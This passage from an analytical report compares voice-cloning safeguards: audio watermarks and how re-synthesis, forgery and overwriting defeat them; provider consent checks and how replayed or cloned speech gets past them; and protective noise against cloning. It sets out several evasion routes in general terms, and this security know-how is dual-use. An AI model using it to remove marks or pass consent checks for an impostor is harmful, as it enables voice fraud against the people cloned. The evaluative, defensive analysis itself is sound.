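In the same month, *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reached average removal rates of 92% and 96% on two speech collections without access to the watermarking models. *ScrambleMark* (2026) reports evading commercial watermarks nearly 97% of the time on average without querying a watermark reader.

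Wen and colleagues, Özer and colleagues, and Zhong and colleagues did not test SynthID, the watermark that OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs use. Google DeepMind may have made it more robust than the published schemes they did test. But SynthID also has to be inaudible, so software that keeps only the words and the voice should in principle remove it too.

### Marks designed to survive re-creation

One defense is to simulate neural codecs while training the watermark, as developers already do with noise and compression. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that the choice of training codec strongly affects robustness. Two codecs that combine low bit rates with good sound gave promising robustness even against neural codecs not used in training. *NeuMark* (2026) also trains on simulated codec re-synthesis, and places the watermark in the codec's own tokens,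 which survive re-synthesis better than fine acoustic detail. Both papers tested neural codecs and ordinary signal processing, attacks that require no knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

Liu and colleagues tested their scheme, THRIVE, against a wider range of re-creation attacks. Most schemes insert the mark at one point during speech generation, but THRIVE inserts it into the model's internal representations and also lets it influence later stages. Two decoders extract the mark, one from the waveform and one from the spectrogram, and for each bit the software uses whichever decoder seems more reliable. The attacker may choose any re-creation model but has access only to the finished speech.

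THRIVE recovers an average of 87.6% of the message bits after re-creation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would recover 50% and the message has only 16 bits. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of marked recordings that were detected ranged from 23% to 99%, depending on the re-creation model and on which of two speech generators carried the mark.

Groot, an older scheme, recovered a smaller share of its bits correctly against most vocoders, yet it detected its mark in at least 90% of recordings after every attack in the comparison. A long message with many errors can be better evidence of a mark than a short one with few. By chance, about 50 of Groot's 100 bits would match, with a standard deviation of 5, so 72 matches are very strong evidence of a mark. With a 16-bit message, chance gives about 8 matches with a standard deviation of 2, so even 13 matches are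 less convincing.

Tracing audio to a customer requires recovering the watermark's message as well as detecting the watermark. Liu and colleagues gave each of 10,000 candidate users a different message, then picked the user whose message was closest to what the watermark readers recovered. This identified the right user 93% to 95% of the time after ordinary processing, but only 27% to 39% of the time after re-creation. A provider could treat such a match as a lead to check against its own records, but not as proof.

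The comparison also omits voice conversion, the most damaging attack, though it covers neural codecs, vocoders and two enhancement systems. The enhancement systems were evidently mild, because AudioSeal's mark survived both completely. THRIVE's reader recognised between 37% and 99% of recordings after the same treatment, so the newer scheme was less robust to these systems than the older one.

#### Marks in the choice of tokens

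A mark hidden in the choice of speech tokens is hard to read, because many tokens change when the reader converts the sound back. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, passed a large collection of audio through a codec twice and counted which tokens it confused with each other. They grouped the tokens that it often confuses into clusters. During generation, a secret rule divides the clusters into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the software makes tokens from favoured clusters somewhat more likely. The reader counts tokens from favoured clusters and calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Its expected value is

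E[z] = √N × (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)) × rʰ⁺¹.

Here N is the number of tokens, γ is the share of favoured tokens expected by chance, and g is the share the model produces. The reader puts each token into the right cluster with probability r, and the secret rule depends on the h tokens before the current one. Because errors affect both the current token and the ones before it, a small improvement in r raises z substantially. In the earlier token scheme by Wu and colleagues, about 60% of individual tokens survived, but about 78% stayed in the right cluster. With h = 1, raising r from 0.60 to 0.78 would multiply z by (0.78/0.60)², or about 1.7.

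On conversational speech from the model Moshi, the chance of seeing such a count in unmarked audio was typically around 1 in 10⁴², which is very strong evidence for the mark. After re-synthesis with four neural codecs, the chance was still between 1 in 10³² and 1 in 10⁴⁰. Cropping weakened the evidence most, raising the chance to about 1 in 10¹⁶. These figures are averages, so some individual recordings may have lost the mark. Milis and colleagues name changes in timing as the scheme's main limitation.

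They attacked the scheme with filters, noise, codecs, cropping and speed changes, none of which exploits knowledge of how it works. An attacker who knew the clusters could look for small changes that push tokens from one cluster into another. The main results don't include voice conversion, which keeps the words but changes how they sound, and so might change most of the tokens. Tse and colleagues similarly tested the mark in the generator's starting noise against compression, cropping, speed changes and echo, but not against re-creation of the speech.

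#### Marks in the wording

Voice conversion has to preserve the words, or the attacker's message is lost. Chu and colleagues therefore put the mark there. Their system, SSTMark, transcribes the generated speech, replaces some words with synonyms and has a text-to-speech model speak the new version. A secret key gives every word a 0 or a 1, depending also on the word before it. In ordinary text about half the words get a 1, and the system picks synonyms that raise this share. The reader transcribes a suspicious recording and computes

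z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/N),

where p is the share of words with a 1 and N is the number of words.

Sound quality hardly affects the detection of SSTMark's watermark as long as speech-recognition software can still transcribe the recording. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in 91% of untouched recordings, and in 88% to 92% of recordings altered by noise, filtering, speed changes, ordinary compression or neural codecs. No other scheme in the comparison was as steady, though several detected the watermark in every untouched recording.

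Chu and colleagues also tested an optimiser, which queried the reader up to 500 times and used its yes-or-no answers to adjust the waveform. When this attack succeeded against SSTMark, it left the speech badly distorted, with a score below 1.3 on the PESQ quality scale. Against AudioSeal, it hid the mark within 100 queries and left the speech with a score of 4.1, close to the maximum. Letting the public query a reader therefore carries a risk, even if the reader returns only a yes or a no.

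SSTMark puts its watermark in the wording, so altering the waveform is a poor way to attack it. An attacker who knew this would change the wording, but the main experiments don't include that attack. Short messages are also harder to identify because they need a stronger bias towards words with a 1. To keep false alarms below 1%, the detector needs at least 63 such words out of 100, but 16 out of 20. The test recordings lasted about 40 seconds on average, and a fraudulent voicemail can be much shorter.

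The method also suits an assistant that composes its own answers better than a cloning service, where customers expect to hear the script they paid to have read. A fraudster also expects the script to be read as written, because it must include a particular name and sum of money. And since the mark is in the words, the detector will flag genuine speech as synthetic when a person reads a marked text aloud.

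### Forged and overwritten marks

Reading a marked text aloud forges a mark by accident, and anyone who has the embedding program can easily forge one on purpose. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) examines attackers who add a second mark to an already marked recording. If both marks came from the same scheme, the second destroyed the first, and the detector recovered the forged message without errors. Training the embedder differently apparently didn't prevent this. If the attacker used a different scheme, the original mark stayed readable, so the recording carried two marks that could identify different sources.

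Overwriting a watermark lets a provider's customer make cloned speech look like it came from another company or customer. Adding a watermark to genuine speech is probably more harmful, and simpler because there is no earlier mark to replace. The marked copy would help a politician deny a real recording, as would a processed copy that sets off a detector. Most people would find a positive result from the provider's own tool more convincing than a detector's score.

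Even occasional forgery makes a positive result much less convincing. Suppose half the disputed recordings are clones, and a detector finds marks in 30% of the clones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine recordings. If it finds a mark, the probability that the recording is a clone is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.001), or 99.7%. If attackers have added forged marks to a tenth of the genuine recordings, the probability falls to about 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

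Keeping the embedder private prevents the simplest forgeries but may not prevent all of them, because a service that offers voice conversion marks whatever it produces. Someone could submit a genuine recording, have the service convert it into the same speaker's voice, and receive a marked copy with the same words. The mark would correctly show that the audio came from the service, but listeners would wrongly conclude that the speaker never said those words. This would be harder if the provider checked that the speaker had consented.

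*KeyBound* (2026) describes a watermark that the provider embeds with a secret key and ties to the particular recording, so that a mark copied onto other audio should fail the check. The defence is meant to work even if the attacker knows everything except the key, which is a much harder test than those above. The paper tests it against attempts to read, forge and transplant the message.

However, two of their assumptions don't match how companies use watermarks. They assume the attacker can't query a watermark reader that holds the key, but OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs all let the public query theirs. They also assume the attacker works from a single marked recording, but anyone with an account at a large provider can generate as many as they like. Because the scheme reuses a fixed pattern, its developers don't claim protection against an attacker who compares many recordings or already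 knows a message.

### Detectors that learn the watermark

Watermarks can also weaken the detectors that people rely on when no mark is present. *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025) points out that even inaudible marks alter the speech signal and can lead a detector to misclassify it. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, found a more serious problem in training. Chatterbox and some commercial services mark their output by default, so many of the recent fakes in a training set carry marks, while the genuine speech does not. A detector trained on such data can get good results by recognising the mark instead of the traces of synthesis.

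To isolate the effect, they trained two copies of the detector AASIST on the 2019 ASVspoof data. The only difference was that every fake in the second copy's training data carried the Perth watermark. The table shows equal error rates (EERs).

| Test recordings | Ordinary training | Training on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes marked, genuine speech unmarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
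| Fakes unmarked, genuine speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The second detector looked excellent when the fakes were marked. When they were unmarked, it missed 80% of them at its normal threshold, while the first detector missed 37%. When the researchers marked the genuine recordings, the second detector flagged 58% of them as fake, while the first flagged 0.3%. The second detector also did worse on the celebrity recordings that Müller, Czempin and colleagues collected, with an EER of 27.4% instead of 18.7%. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

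An attacker who removes a watermark could defeat two safeguards at once. ElevenLabs' checking tool, for example, uses an ordinary classifier when it finds no watermark. If the company trained that classifier on watermarked speech, it would be least reliable on files without a detectable watermark, which are the only files it checks.

Watermarks only partly affected a commercial detector. Müller and Debus tested it on 100 genuine English recordings and on watermarked copies of them. It flagged as fake 4% of the unmarked recordings, 13% of those marked with Perth, 10% with SilentCipher, 7% with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. In a sample this small, the difference between 4% and 7% could be chance. The Perth result is more convincing because the vendor confirmed that the detector's training data contained a lot of speech with that mark. The detector still caught essentially all fakes, marked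 or not, so it had also learned real traces of synthesis. For this product, the practical danger is false alarms on genuine speech that has been watermarked.

Retraining the detector fixed the problem in the laboratory. The researchers added a second copy of the training data with the watermark on every recording, genuine and fake, so that the mark no longer predicted the label. The equal error rate (EER) on unmarked recordings fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector with ordinary training. After retraining, marking genuine speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

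This remedy requires being able to mark genuine speech, and Müller and Debus tested it only with Perth. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which developed Perth and publishes its code. A detector vendor can't use the remedy with SynthID unless Google or one of its partners marks the genuine recordings or supplies unmarked fakes. Keeping the embedder private makes forgery harder, but it also prevents other companies from training their detectors to ignore the mark.

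## How providers check that a speaker has consented

A consent check is meant to stop a provider from cloning a voice without the speaker's permission, whereas detectors and watermarks deal with cloned speech that already exists. Consent is hard to verify because the provider doesn't know the speaker and usually has no recordings of them except those the customer supplies. A check can establish that somebody read a sentence aloud, or that two recordings contain the same voice, but neither proves that the speaker agreed to the clone.

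### From a ticked box to a human reviewer

In March 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning services from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew, testers could clone an employee's voice from existing audio at these four companies after ticking a box or making a similar declaration that they had the right to do so.

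A ticked box proves only that the customer claimed to have the speaker's consent. Ticking it takes an honest customer a second, and it gives the provider grounds to close the account of anyone who lied, but it doesn't stop a fraudster, who has no reason to answer truthfully. Price was not much of a barrier in 2025 either. NBC Miami reports that a custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four providers.

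Requiring a recorded consent statement is a stronger check. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* sets out a fixed sentence in which speakers declare that they own the voice and agree to Google making a synthetic model of it. Customers submit it as an audio file of up to ten seconds and can't change the wording. OpenAI uses the same English sentence with its own name in place of Google's. Hardly anyone has said this in a podcast or a voicemail, so the requirement stops a customer who has only ordinary recordings of the victim and no means of faking the sentence. But the wording never changes, so one convincing fake can be reused for many requests. Honest speakers need less than a minute to record the statement, provided they speak a supported language, of which OpenAI lists 16.

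A statement on its own could come from anybody, so some providers compare the voice in it with the voice in the sample. The software turns the two recordings into speaker embeddings, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The provider accepts the pair of recordings if their similarity score, s, is above a threshold. Microsoft runs this check on a statement in which speakers give their name and the name of the company that will use their voice. Naming the company makes it harder to reuse a statement recorded for another company. The speaker's name adds less protection, because the customer types it into a form and the documented procedure doesn't compare it with any identity record.

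A match shows that the consent statement and the voice sample contain the same voice, assuming both are real speech. The check sometimes rejects honest speakers whose microphone or room has changed. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* therefore calls for the same settings, environment and speaking style in both recordings, which may be hard for someone whose good recordings are several years old.

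Requiring the speaker to read a random phrase live prevents the reuse of old recordings. According to an undated ElevenLabs guide, a speaker verifying a professional clone has ten seconds to read a displayed prompt aloud and must sound like the person in the uploaded audio. The provider still has to assume that the sound reaching the microphone comes from a person speaking at that moment.

Requiring a live recording is a much weaker check when the provider doesn't control what the speaker says. Resemble AI made the Consumer Reports testers record in real time, and they got around this by playing a recording of the employee from a computer. IT Brew reported that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation, so the restriction did at least lower its quality.

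An identity document such as a passport can show who the customer is, but it contains no sample of the holder's voice, so the provider still needs to link the voice to the holder, for instance with a video in which the holder reads a phrase. Requiring documents also reduces honest users' privacy and excludes people without suitable papers. ElevenLabs once considered checking every request by hand and requiring full identification before cloning, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*.

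Manual review can be the strongest check if the reviewer phones the speaker's employer or agent, or examines a contract, because a cloning program can't produce that evidence. Listening to the recordings adds little, since people are poor at recognising clones by ear. For its older studio-quality product, Google Cloud reviewed each intended use and also asked the voice actor to record a sentence that Google chose. Such reviews take up staff time and can last days, so a provider can't easily combine them with instant cloning.

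#### People who have lost their voice

A spoken consent check is most likely to exclude people who can no longer speak, for whom cloning is especially valuable. Someone who has lost their voice to illness may have hours of old recordings and the right to use them, but can't read out a new phrase. The video company Runway requires the speaker to record consent in its app, and Runway's *Voice verification* states that there are no exceptions.

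People with impaired speech can fail a spoken consent check because speech-recognition software may not understand the sentence they say, or because their voice may have changed too much to match old recordings. Asking them only to tick a box would avoid both problems but would also let fraudsters through.

ElevenLabs lets customers make professional clones only of their own voices, even if another person consents (*Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*). The other person has to make and verify the clone on a separate account and can then share it privately. This is sensible for a voice actor and a publisher, but it doesn't help a daughter who wants to use family videos to restore her father's voice after his stroke.

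For patients who have lost their voice, a human reviewer could accept evidence such as a letter from a speech therapist, together with proof that the recordings belong to the patient. Fraudsters would then have a reason to claim that they had lost their voice too, so the exception is only as secure as the documents it relies on. A provider that offers it must also expect to spend more on each of these requests than on an ordinary clone.

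### What has changed since 2025, and who asks for what

Of the six companies that Consumer Reports tested, Speechify has documented the clearest change, at least in the API it sells to developers. Customers used to supply a name and an email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* announces that the company stopped accepting this proof from all customers on 23 September 2026. Speechify normally gives customers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but allowed less time because it regards unchecked cloning as a safety liability.

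Speechify now gives the speaker a single-use phrase to read aloud, which expires quickly. Its software transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase and the voice against the sample, and keeps the recording as evidence. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* adds that only paying customers can clone voices and that permission relayed by someone else isn't enough.

Speechify's check still has two gaps. Voices that customers cloned under the old rules still work, even if the only evidence of consent is a name and an email address. Speechify also tells customers to record the speaker reading the phrase, but it receives the recording as an audio file from the customer's own software, and the file doesn't prove that the speaker read the phrase.

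ElevenLabs' requirements are harder to establish because its own pages conflict. The undated guide requires only a confirmation of rights for instant clones, but *Voice cloning*, part of ElevenLabs' current documentation, describes a "voice captcha" for both instant and professional clones. The guide is probably older, in which case ElevenLabs has closed the gap that Consumer Reports found. According to the documentation, the captcha shows that the requester was present and took part, but can't guarantee that the recording belongs to that person.

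In 2025, ElevenLabs defended itself by pointing to other safeguards, which Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists as customer screening, a voice captcha and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. None of these prevented Consumer Reports from cloning its employee's voice.

The findings on Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Resemble AI describe their products in March 2025 and may no longer apply.

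Microsoft requires a spoken statement of consent for both kinds of voice clone it offers, and restricts both to customers and uses it has approved. A "personal voice" takes under five seconds to create from a minute of speech, while a "professional voice" needs at least 300 recorded utterances and 20 to 40 hours of computing.

Businesses use Microsoft's personal voice feature to build apps in which users clone their own voices. Microsoft checks the businesses and leaves them to deal with the users. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires these businesses to make users record inside the app and to block existing recordings. But Microsoft's consent service accepts uploaded files, so Microsoft relies on each business to follow these terms and implement them well enough to ensure that users speak live.

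In June 2026 Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-2, which can copy a voice from as little as five seconds of audio. Its *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* describes the usual procedure, in which a customer applies for access and then uploads a recorded consent statement with a voice sample. This makes unauthorised cloning harder, but the provider still can't be sure where the recordings came from, so the claim in the company's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible" is too strong.

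OpenAI likewise limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who must contact its sales team. It rejects a sample whose voice doesn't match the consent statement, but accepts one statement for several clones of the same speaker. An organisation can have at most 20 cloned voices. For its Gemini models, Google requires both reference audio and consent audio and allows 200 custom voices per project, according to its developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*. In the Google Cloud version, customers hold each cloned voice as a text key and can accumulate any number of keys.

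| Provider | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice captcha | Random phrase, voice match, own voice only |
| Microsoft | Approved customers, fixed statement, voice match | Same as for instant clones |
| Google Cloud | Fixed statement | Review of the use, sentence chosen by Google (older product) |
| OpenAI | Eligible customers, fixed statement, voice match | No separate rules |
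| Speechify | Single-use phrase, voice match | No separate rules |
| Resemble AI, March 2025 | Recording made in real time | Not assessed |
| Descript, March 2025 | Recorded consent statement | Not assessed |

Companies that choose their customers tend to use the weaker spoken check. Microsoft and OpenAI accept a sentence that anyone can look up in advance, while ElevenLabs and Speechify, which sell to the public, ask for a new one each time. The two approaches would work well together because each covers some of the other's gaps. Selecting customers keeps out most casual fraudsters, but it doesn't stop a dishonest user from signing up for an approved customer's app.

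### One developer's account of the gap

PatientDesk AI's Alania-2, a Turkish speech system for telephone assistants and narration, shows how much the two kinds of check can differ within one product. It makes instant clones from 3 to 30 seconds of recorded speech. For a professional clone, the company trains a small add-on to the model with one to five minutes of speech, which takes less than five minutes in all. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alania-2* that every customer must declare that the speaker has consented, and this declaration is the only check for an instant clone.

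For a professional clone, the speaker must also read a random sentence aloud in the browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Speech-recognition software must recognise the sentence, and the similarity between the reading and the uploaded recordings must reach 0.45. Saygili and colleagues tested this threshold on recordings of 13 consenting speakers. It rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different speakers. In a live trial, another person's reading scored 0.20 and failed within three seconds.

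The figure for impostors is based on 2,460 pairs, about 11 of which the check wrongly accepted. The figure for genuine speakers is less reliable because it is based on only 84 pairs. It must be an estimate rather than a count, since 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair. Even if the check had accepted all 84 and they were independent, the true rejection rate could be as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. The pairs also come from people who had agreed to contribute to speech research, presumably on decent equipment, so customers with a cold or a cheap headset may fail more often.

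Saygili and colleagues justify the stricter rule for professional clones on the grounds that they reproduce a voice closely. Their average similarity to the real speaker is 0.77, against 0.65 for instant clones. But if fraud is the main worry, instant clones may well be more dangerous, because a fraudster on a telephone line doesn't need the best possible copy and may have only a short recording of the victim.

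The developers acknowledge that the customer's word is the only protection against misuse of instant clones, and they plan to add live verification. This would add a few seconds, which matter little to someone already waiting for a training job but would be noticeable in a product whose selling point is that the voice is ready at once.

### Clones from a less careful service

Developers of voice cloning try to produce speech that speaker verification software will accept as the right person's, so the voice match in a consent check becomes less informative as cloning improves. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Voice-2's output is indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice in evaluations of speaker similarity. This means that a similarity test of this kind can't show whether a consent statement came from the speaker or from the generator.

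The figures for Alania-2 support the same conclusion. Its instant clones had an average similarity to the real speaker of 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio, and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. If the consent check uses the same measure, these averages are all well above its threshold of 0.45. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would exclude the average instant clone but not the average professional one, and would probably also reject many genuine speakers.

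Saygili and colleagues' service refuses to synthesise any sentence that a speaker has to read for a pending consent check, so nobody can pass the check with an instant clone from the same company. Other companies don't know which sentences to refuse. Providers could share a list of pending phrases, but somebody running an open-weight model could ignore it.

The central weakness of spoken consent is that even when a provider requires an unpredictable phrase in a matching voice, an attacker may be able to produce it with a clone made at a service that has neither requirement. IT Brew and NBC Miami each report that Consumer Reports named this as the way around Descript's consent statement. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), which presents an experimental check for open models, warns that another speech system could generate the phrases its check requires.

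No published study appears to have measured how often such an attack succeeds. Hugging Face's warning and Consumer Reports' remark about Descript are reasoned judgements without success rates, and the similarity scores above are indirect evidence. This gap is surprising because the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could clone consenting volunteers' voices at one service and count how many of the clones another service accepts, though they would probably need the second provider's permission. ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?* warns that evading voice verification may lead to a permanent ban.

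An attacker who already has a clone often doesn't need to fool a second provider to make a single fraudulent call. In that case, the careful provider's check protects its own reputation but not the victim. The check matters more when the careful provider offers something better, such as a more accurate voice, another language or faster responses. An attacker could then use a mediocre clone to pass the check and get a good one. How much a strict check protects the public therefore depends on how good the clones from the least careful services are, which the strict provider can't control.

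### Making a check harder to pass

An unpredictable phrase is easy to add and clearly better than a fixed one. With three million possible sentences, the chance that an attacker already has a recording of the right one is negligible. But cloning software can generate speech from any text, usually within seconds, so neither ElevenLabs' ten-second limit nor Alania-2's 15 minutes is much of an obstacle to an attacker who has prepared a clone. Hugging Face's phrases also name the cloning model and state that the speaker agrees. This makes it harder to trick a person into reading one without realising what it is for than it would be with a random sentence about the weather, but it doesn't make the phrases harder to fake.

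Hugging Face's demonstration also uses the consent recording as the reference for the clone. An attacker who submits synthetic speech gets a clone of that speech, so they cannot use a poor clone to pass the check and then get a better one. The Resemble AI case is consistent with this, since the testers got past the restriction but ended up with an unconvincing clone. In most of the schemes in the table, the consent recording and the sample are separate, and the quality of the clone depends only on the sample.

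The drawback is that the speaker has to record all the audio on the spot. Hugging Face suggests about 20 words, which take roughly eight seconds to say. Judging by the figures for Alania-2, an instant clone would benefit from 20 to 30 seconds, so a provider might ask for three or four sentences. The method isn't practical for ElevenLabs' professional clones, which need about half an hour of good audio.

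#### Limits on attempts

ElevenLabs gives a speaker five attempts at verifying a professional clone. After that, the speaker can wait 24 hours or ask the support team, which may clear the failed attempts, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. The wait may delay an honest speaker with a bad microphone by a day. If each attempt had Alania-2's error rate of 0.45% and the attempts were independent, an impostor who makes no effort to imitate the speaker would get through within five attempts about 2% of the time.

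Security also depends on how much the system reveals after a failed attempt. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who have no recording of the victim but can submit audio to a speaker-verification system and see a similarity score each time. Their best method succeeded in up to 91.65% of cases with 50 queries, whereas an earlier attack under the same conditions needed at least 10,000. They also list an attack that uses only accept-or-reject answers, which takes at least 10,000 queries even though it starts with a recording of the victim.

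These numbers are a strong reason to hide scores, but the danger to consent checks is smaller than they suggest. A customer who wants to clone a particular person's voice normally has recordings of that person already, and supplies the sample against which the provider compares the statement, so there is no secret voice profile to discover. A decent clone may match on the first try, in which case a limit on attempts does not help. Limits are more useful when combined with a detector, because an attacker who fails that test needs to try something different.

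Speechify returns no score, but its error messages distinguish between a misread phrase, a voice that doesn't match and an unusable recording. These messages help an honest speaker work out how to try again instead of giving up, but an attacker can also learn from them which part of the check to work on. The compromise seems reasonable as long as the provider limits the number of attempts and watches for customers who are refused many times.

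#### Running a detector on the consent recording

A detector of synthetic speech is much better suited to a consent check than to a bank's telephone line. The provider can require good audio, knows what the speaker should be saying, and can ask for more evidence if the result is suspicious. Fakes are probably also more common among cloning requests than among ordinary phone calls. Neither Speechify nor Saygili and colleagues mention such a detector in describing their checks.

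Attackers can still play the fake through a loudspeaker, which cut the recall of Neural Defend's detector to about 58%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 consent recordings are replayed clones, and the detector wrongly flags 0.06% of genuine unreplayed speech, as it did in the same tests. It would still catch about 58 fakes and flag only about six honest speakers, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be real, and a provider could check all 64 flagged recordings by hand.

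The provider could also refuse every recording that seems to come from a loudspeaker, whether the voice is real or cloned. This works only when the provider records the speaker through its own website or app. If customers upload files, an attacker can submit the clone directly, without any trace of replay, though the clone detector then has a clean recording to analyze. The provider can also check the file for watermarks, which would reveal clones from any service whose marks it can read.

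The provider should avoid telling customers that the detector caused a refusal, because they could then use the consent check to test which recordings get past the detector.

#### Evidence from outside the audio

Synthetic speech can pass any check that relies only on audio, so the most reliable improvement is to require other evidence. Hugging Face proposes using data from the recording device as evidence that a microphone captured the speech live. This would help against uploaded fakes, but not against fakes played into the microphone through a loudspeaker. A customer who controls the device may also be able to falsify the data.

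ElevenLabs' rule that speakers must verify professional clones on their own accounts is more promising, because an impostor has to open and pay for an account as the speaker, which leaves a trail. But the rule doesn't prove that the account holder is the speaker unless the provider checks the account against an identity document or another independent record.

Ideally, the provider would ask the speaker directly, through a channel the customer doesn't control. This is feasible for a voice actor with an agent, or an executive whose company has a public switchboard. For most private individuals, the provider has only the contact details the customer supplies, and a fraudster would supply a number that an accomplice answers. This makes private individuals the hardest to protect this way, although fraudsters often use their voices to deceive relatives. Confirming these speakers' identities would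 mean collecting documents from every honest customer, including the large majority who only want to clone their own voices.

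## Whether protective noise can stop a recording from being cloned

Protective noise is the one safeguard that speakers can apply themselves. Before publishing a recording, the speaker runs it through software that adds faint noise designed to make cloning software copy the wrong voice. In laboratory tests, this stops most clones made directly from the protected recording, but far fewer when the attacker first uses software built to remove the noise.

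### How the software chooses the noise

Let x be the recording, δ the noise and E the speaker encoder of a cloning system. The software looks for the δ that makes

cos(E(x), E(x + δ))

as small as possible, subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε. Here cos is the cosine similarity that consent checks use to compare voices, D measures how noticeable the change is, and ε is the most the speaker will tolerate. The software starts with some small noise, calculates how each change to the waveform would affect the similarity, adjusts the noise and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. An attacker with a copy of a detector uses the same mathematics to make a fake pass as genuine.

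A speaker rarely knows which cloning system an attacker will use, so protective noise is usually designed to lower the similarity for several encoders at once, in the hope that it also works on others. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines six ways of describing a voice, four of them taken from cloning systems. It also makes speech recognition software transcribe the words incorrectly, because many cloning services transcribe the audio that customers upload and learn pronunciation from the transcript. Automatic captions on a protected video would presumably be wrong too, which is a real problem for deaf viewers.

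The software can push the voice away from the speaker's own or pull it towards another person's. With E2E-VGuard, pushing lowered the clone's similarity to the speaker more than pulling did on all seven systems that cloned voices from a short reference clip. *Silence-the-Mimic* reports that pulling towards a real voice made the protected recordings sound better on three of four cloning systems.

Listeners would probably notice the noise that E2E-VGuard adds, since protected recordings scored 1.9 to 2.3 on the PESQ quality scale, which ends at about 4.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that a protected recording need not be indistinguishable from the original as long as it remains usable. Audible noise may be acceptable in a social media video, but probably not in a voice actor's demo reel.

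*Silence-the-Mimic* limits the noise more directly. It estimates how much noise the speech would mask in each short time slice and narrow frequency band, and after every adjustment it reduces any noise that exceeds that limit by more than a small margin. This gave PESQ scores of 2.4 to 2.9. It took one to four seconds per clip on a data-centre graphics processor, whereas AntiFake, a well-known protection from 2023, took 38 to 58 seconds at its standard setting. E2E-VGuard needs more than a minute and a half on a high-end consumer card.

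### Results without purpose-built cleaning

E2E-VGuard has some of the best results against commercial cloning services. Zhang and colleagues uploaded recordings to services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, whose models they could not inspect. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker fell from 0.689 without protection to 0.203 with it.

Whether 0.203 is low enough depends on the verification system's threshold. Fan and colleagues, whose study of cleaning appears below, used a threshold of 0.25 with the same type of verification model. The average clone would fail at that threshold, but the average is close enough to it that many individual clones could pass.

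The noise also worked on three open models that have no separate speaker encoder and take the voice directly from the reference clip. Similarity fell from 0.52–0.68 to 0.05–0.18. This is encouraging because newer models such as Drama 3 also lack a speaker encoder, but nobody has published a test of protective noise on Drama 3.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the noise with two ordinary denoisers. On two cloning models, the clones' similarity rose from around 0.1 to about 0.25, roughly Fan and colleagues' threshold. Playing the protected recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recording them a metre away didn't help the attacker. Clones from these copies had an average similarity of 0.068, compared with 0.485 for clones from unprotected recordings treated the same way. That test used only ten clips per combination of devices.

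Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CloneShield*, reduce the work of protecting many clips. Their software first finds one disturbance that works for a batch of up to five recordings, weighting them so that it doesn't protect some at the expense of others. It then adjusts the noise for each recording to make it less audible. They counted a clone as blocked if its similarity score was below 0.5:

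| Cloning model | Clones blocked | Similarity of clones | PESQ of protected recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 100% | 0.05–0.08 | 3.7–3.9 |
| XTTSv2 | 93–96% | 0.24–0.26 | 2.5–2.7 |
| IndexTTS | 79–86% | 0.29–0.38 | 2.4–2.8 |

The paper's abstract gives a PESQ score of 3.90 and its introduction gives a success rate of 100%, but the table shows these results only for YourTTS, the oldest of the three models. On IndexTTS, the newest, the noise was easier to hear yet blocked fewer clones.

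#### Cloning models the noise was not built for

Li and colleagues tailored CloneShield's noise to each cloning model and did not test whether noise made for one model works on another. They write that CloneShield performs strongly when tailored, but that the variety of designs and the secrecy of commercial models limit how well such defences work on other models. They propose that providers offer a standard interface to their encoders, so that protection software can generate noise that works on each of them. A provider's decision would not affect a criminal who runs an open-weight model, though the developers of protection software can download that model and build noise against it.

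Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how well protective noise works against cloning systems it wasn't designed for. AntiFake designs its noise against four speaker encoders. On the four cloning systems that use those encoders, at most 6% of clones made from protected recordings passed as the speaker. On OpenVoice and SeedVC, which use other encoders, 33% to 46% passed, with no attempt to remove the noise.

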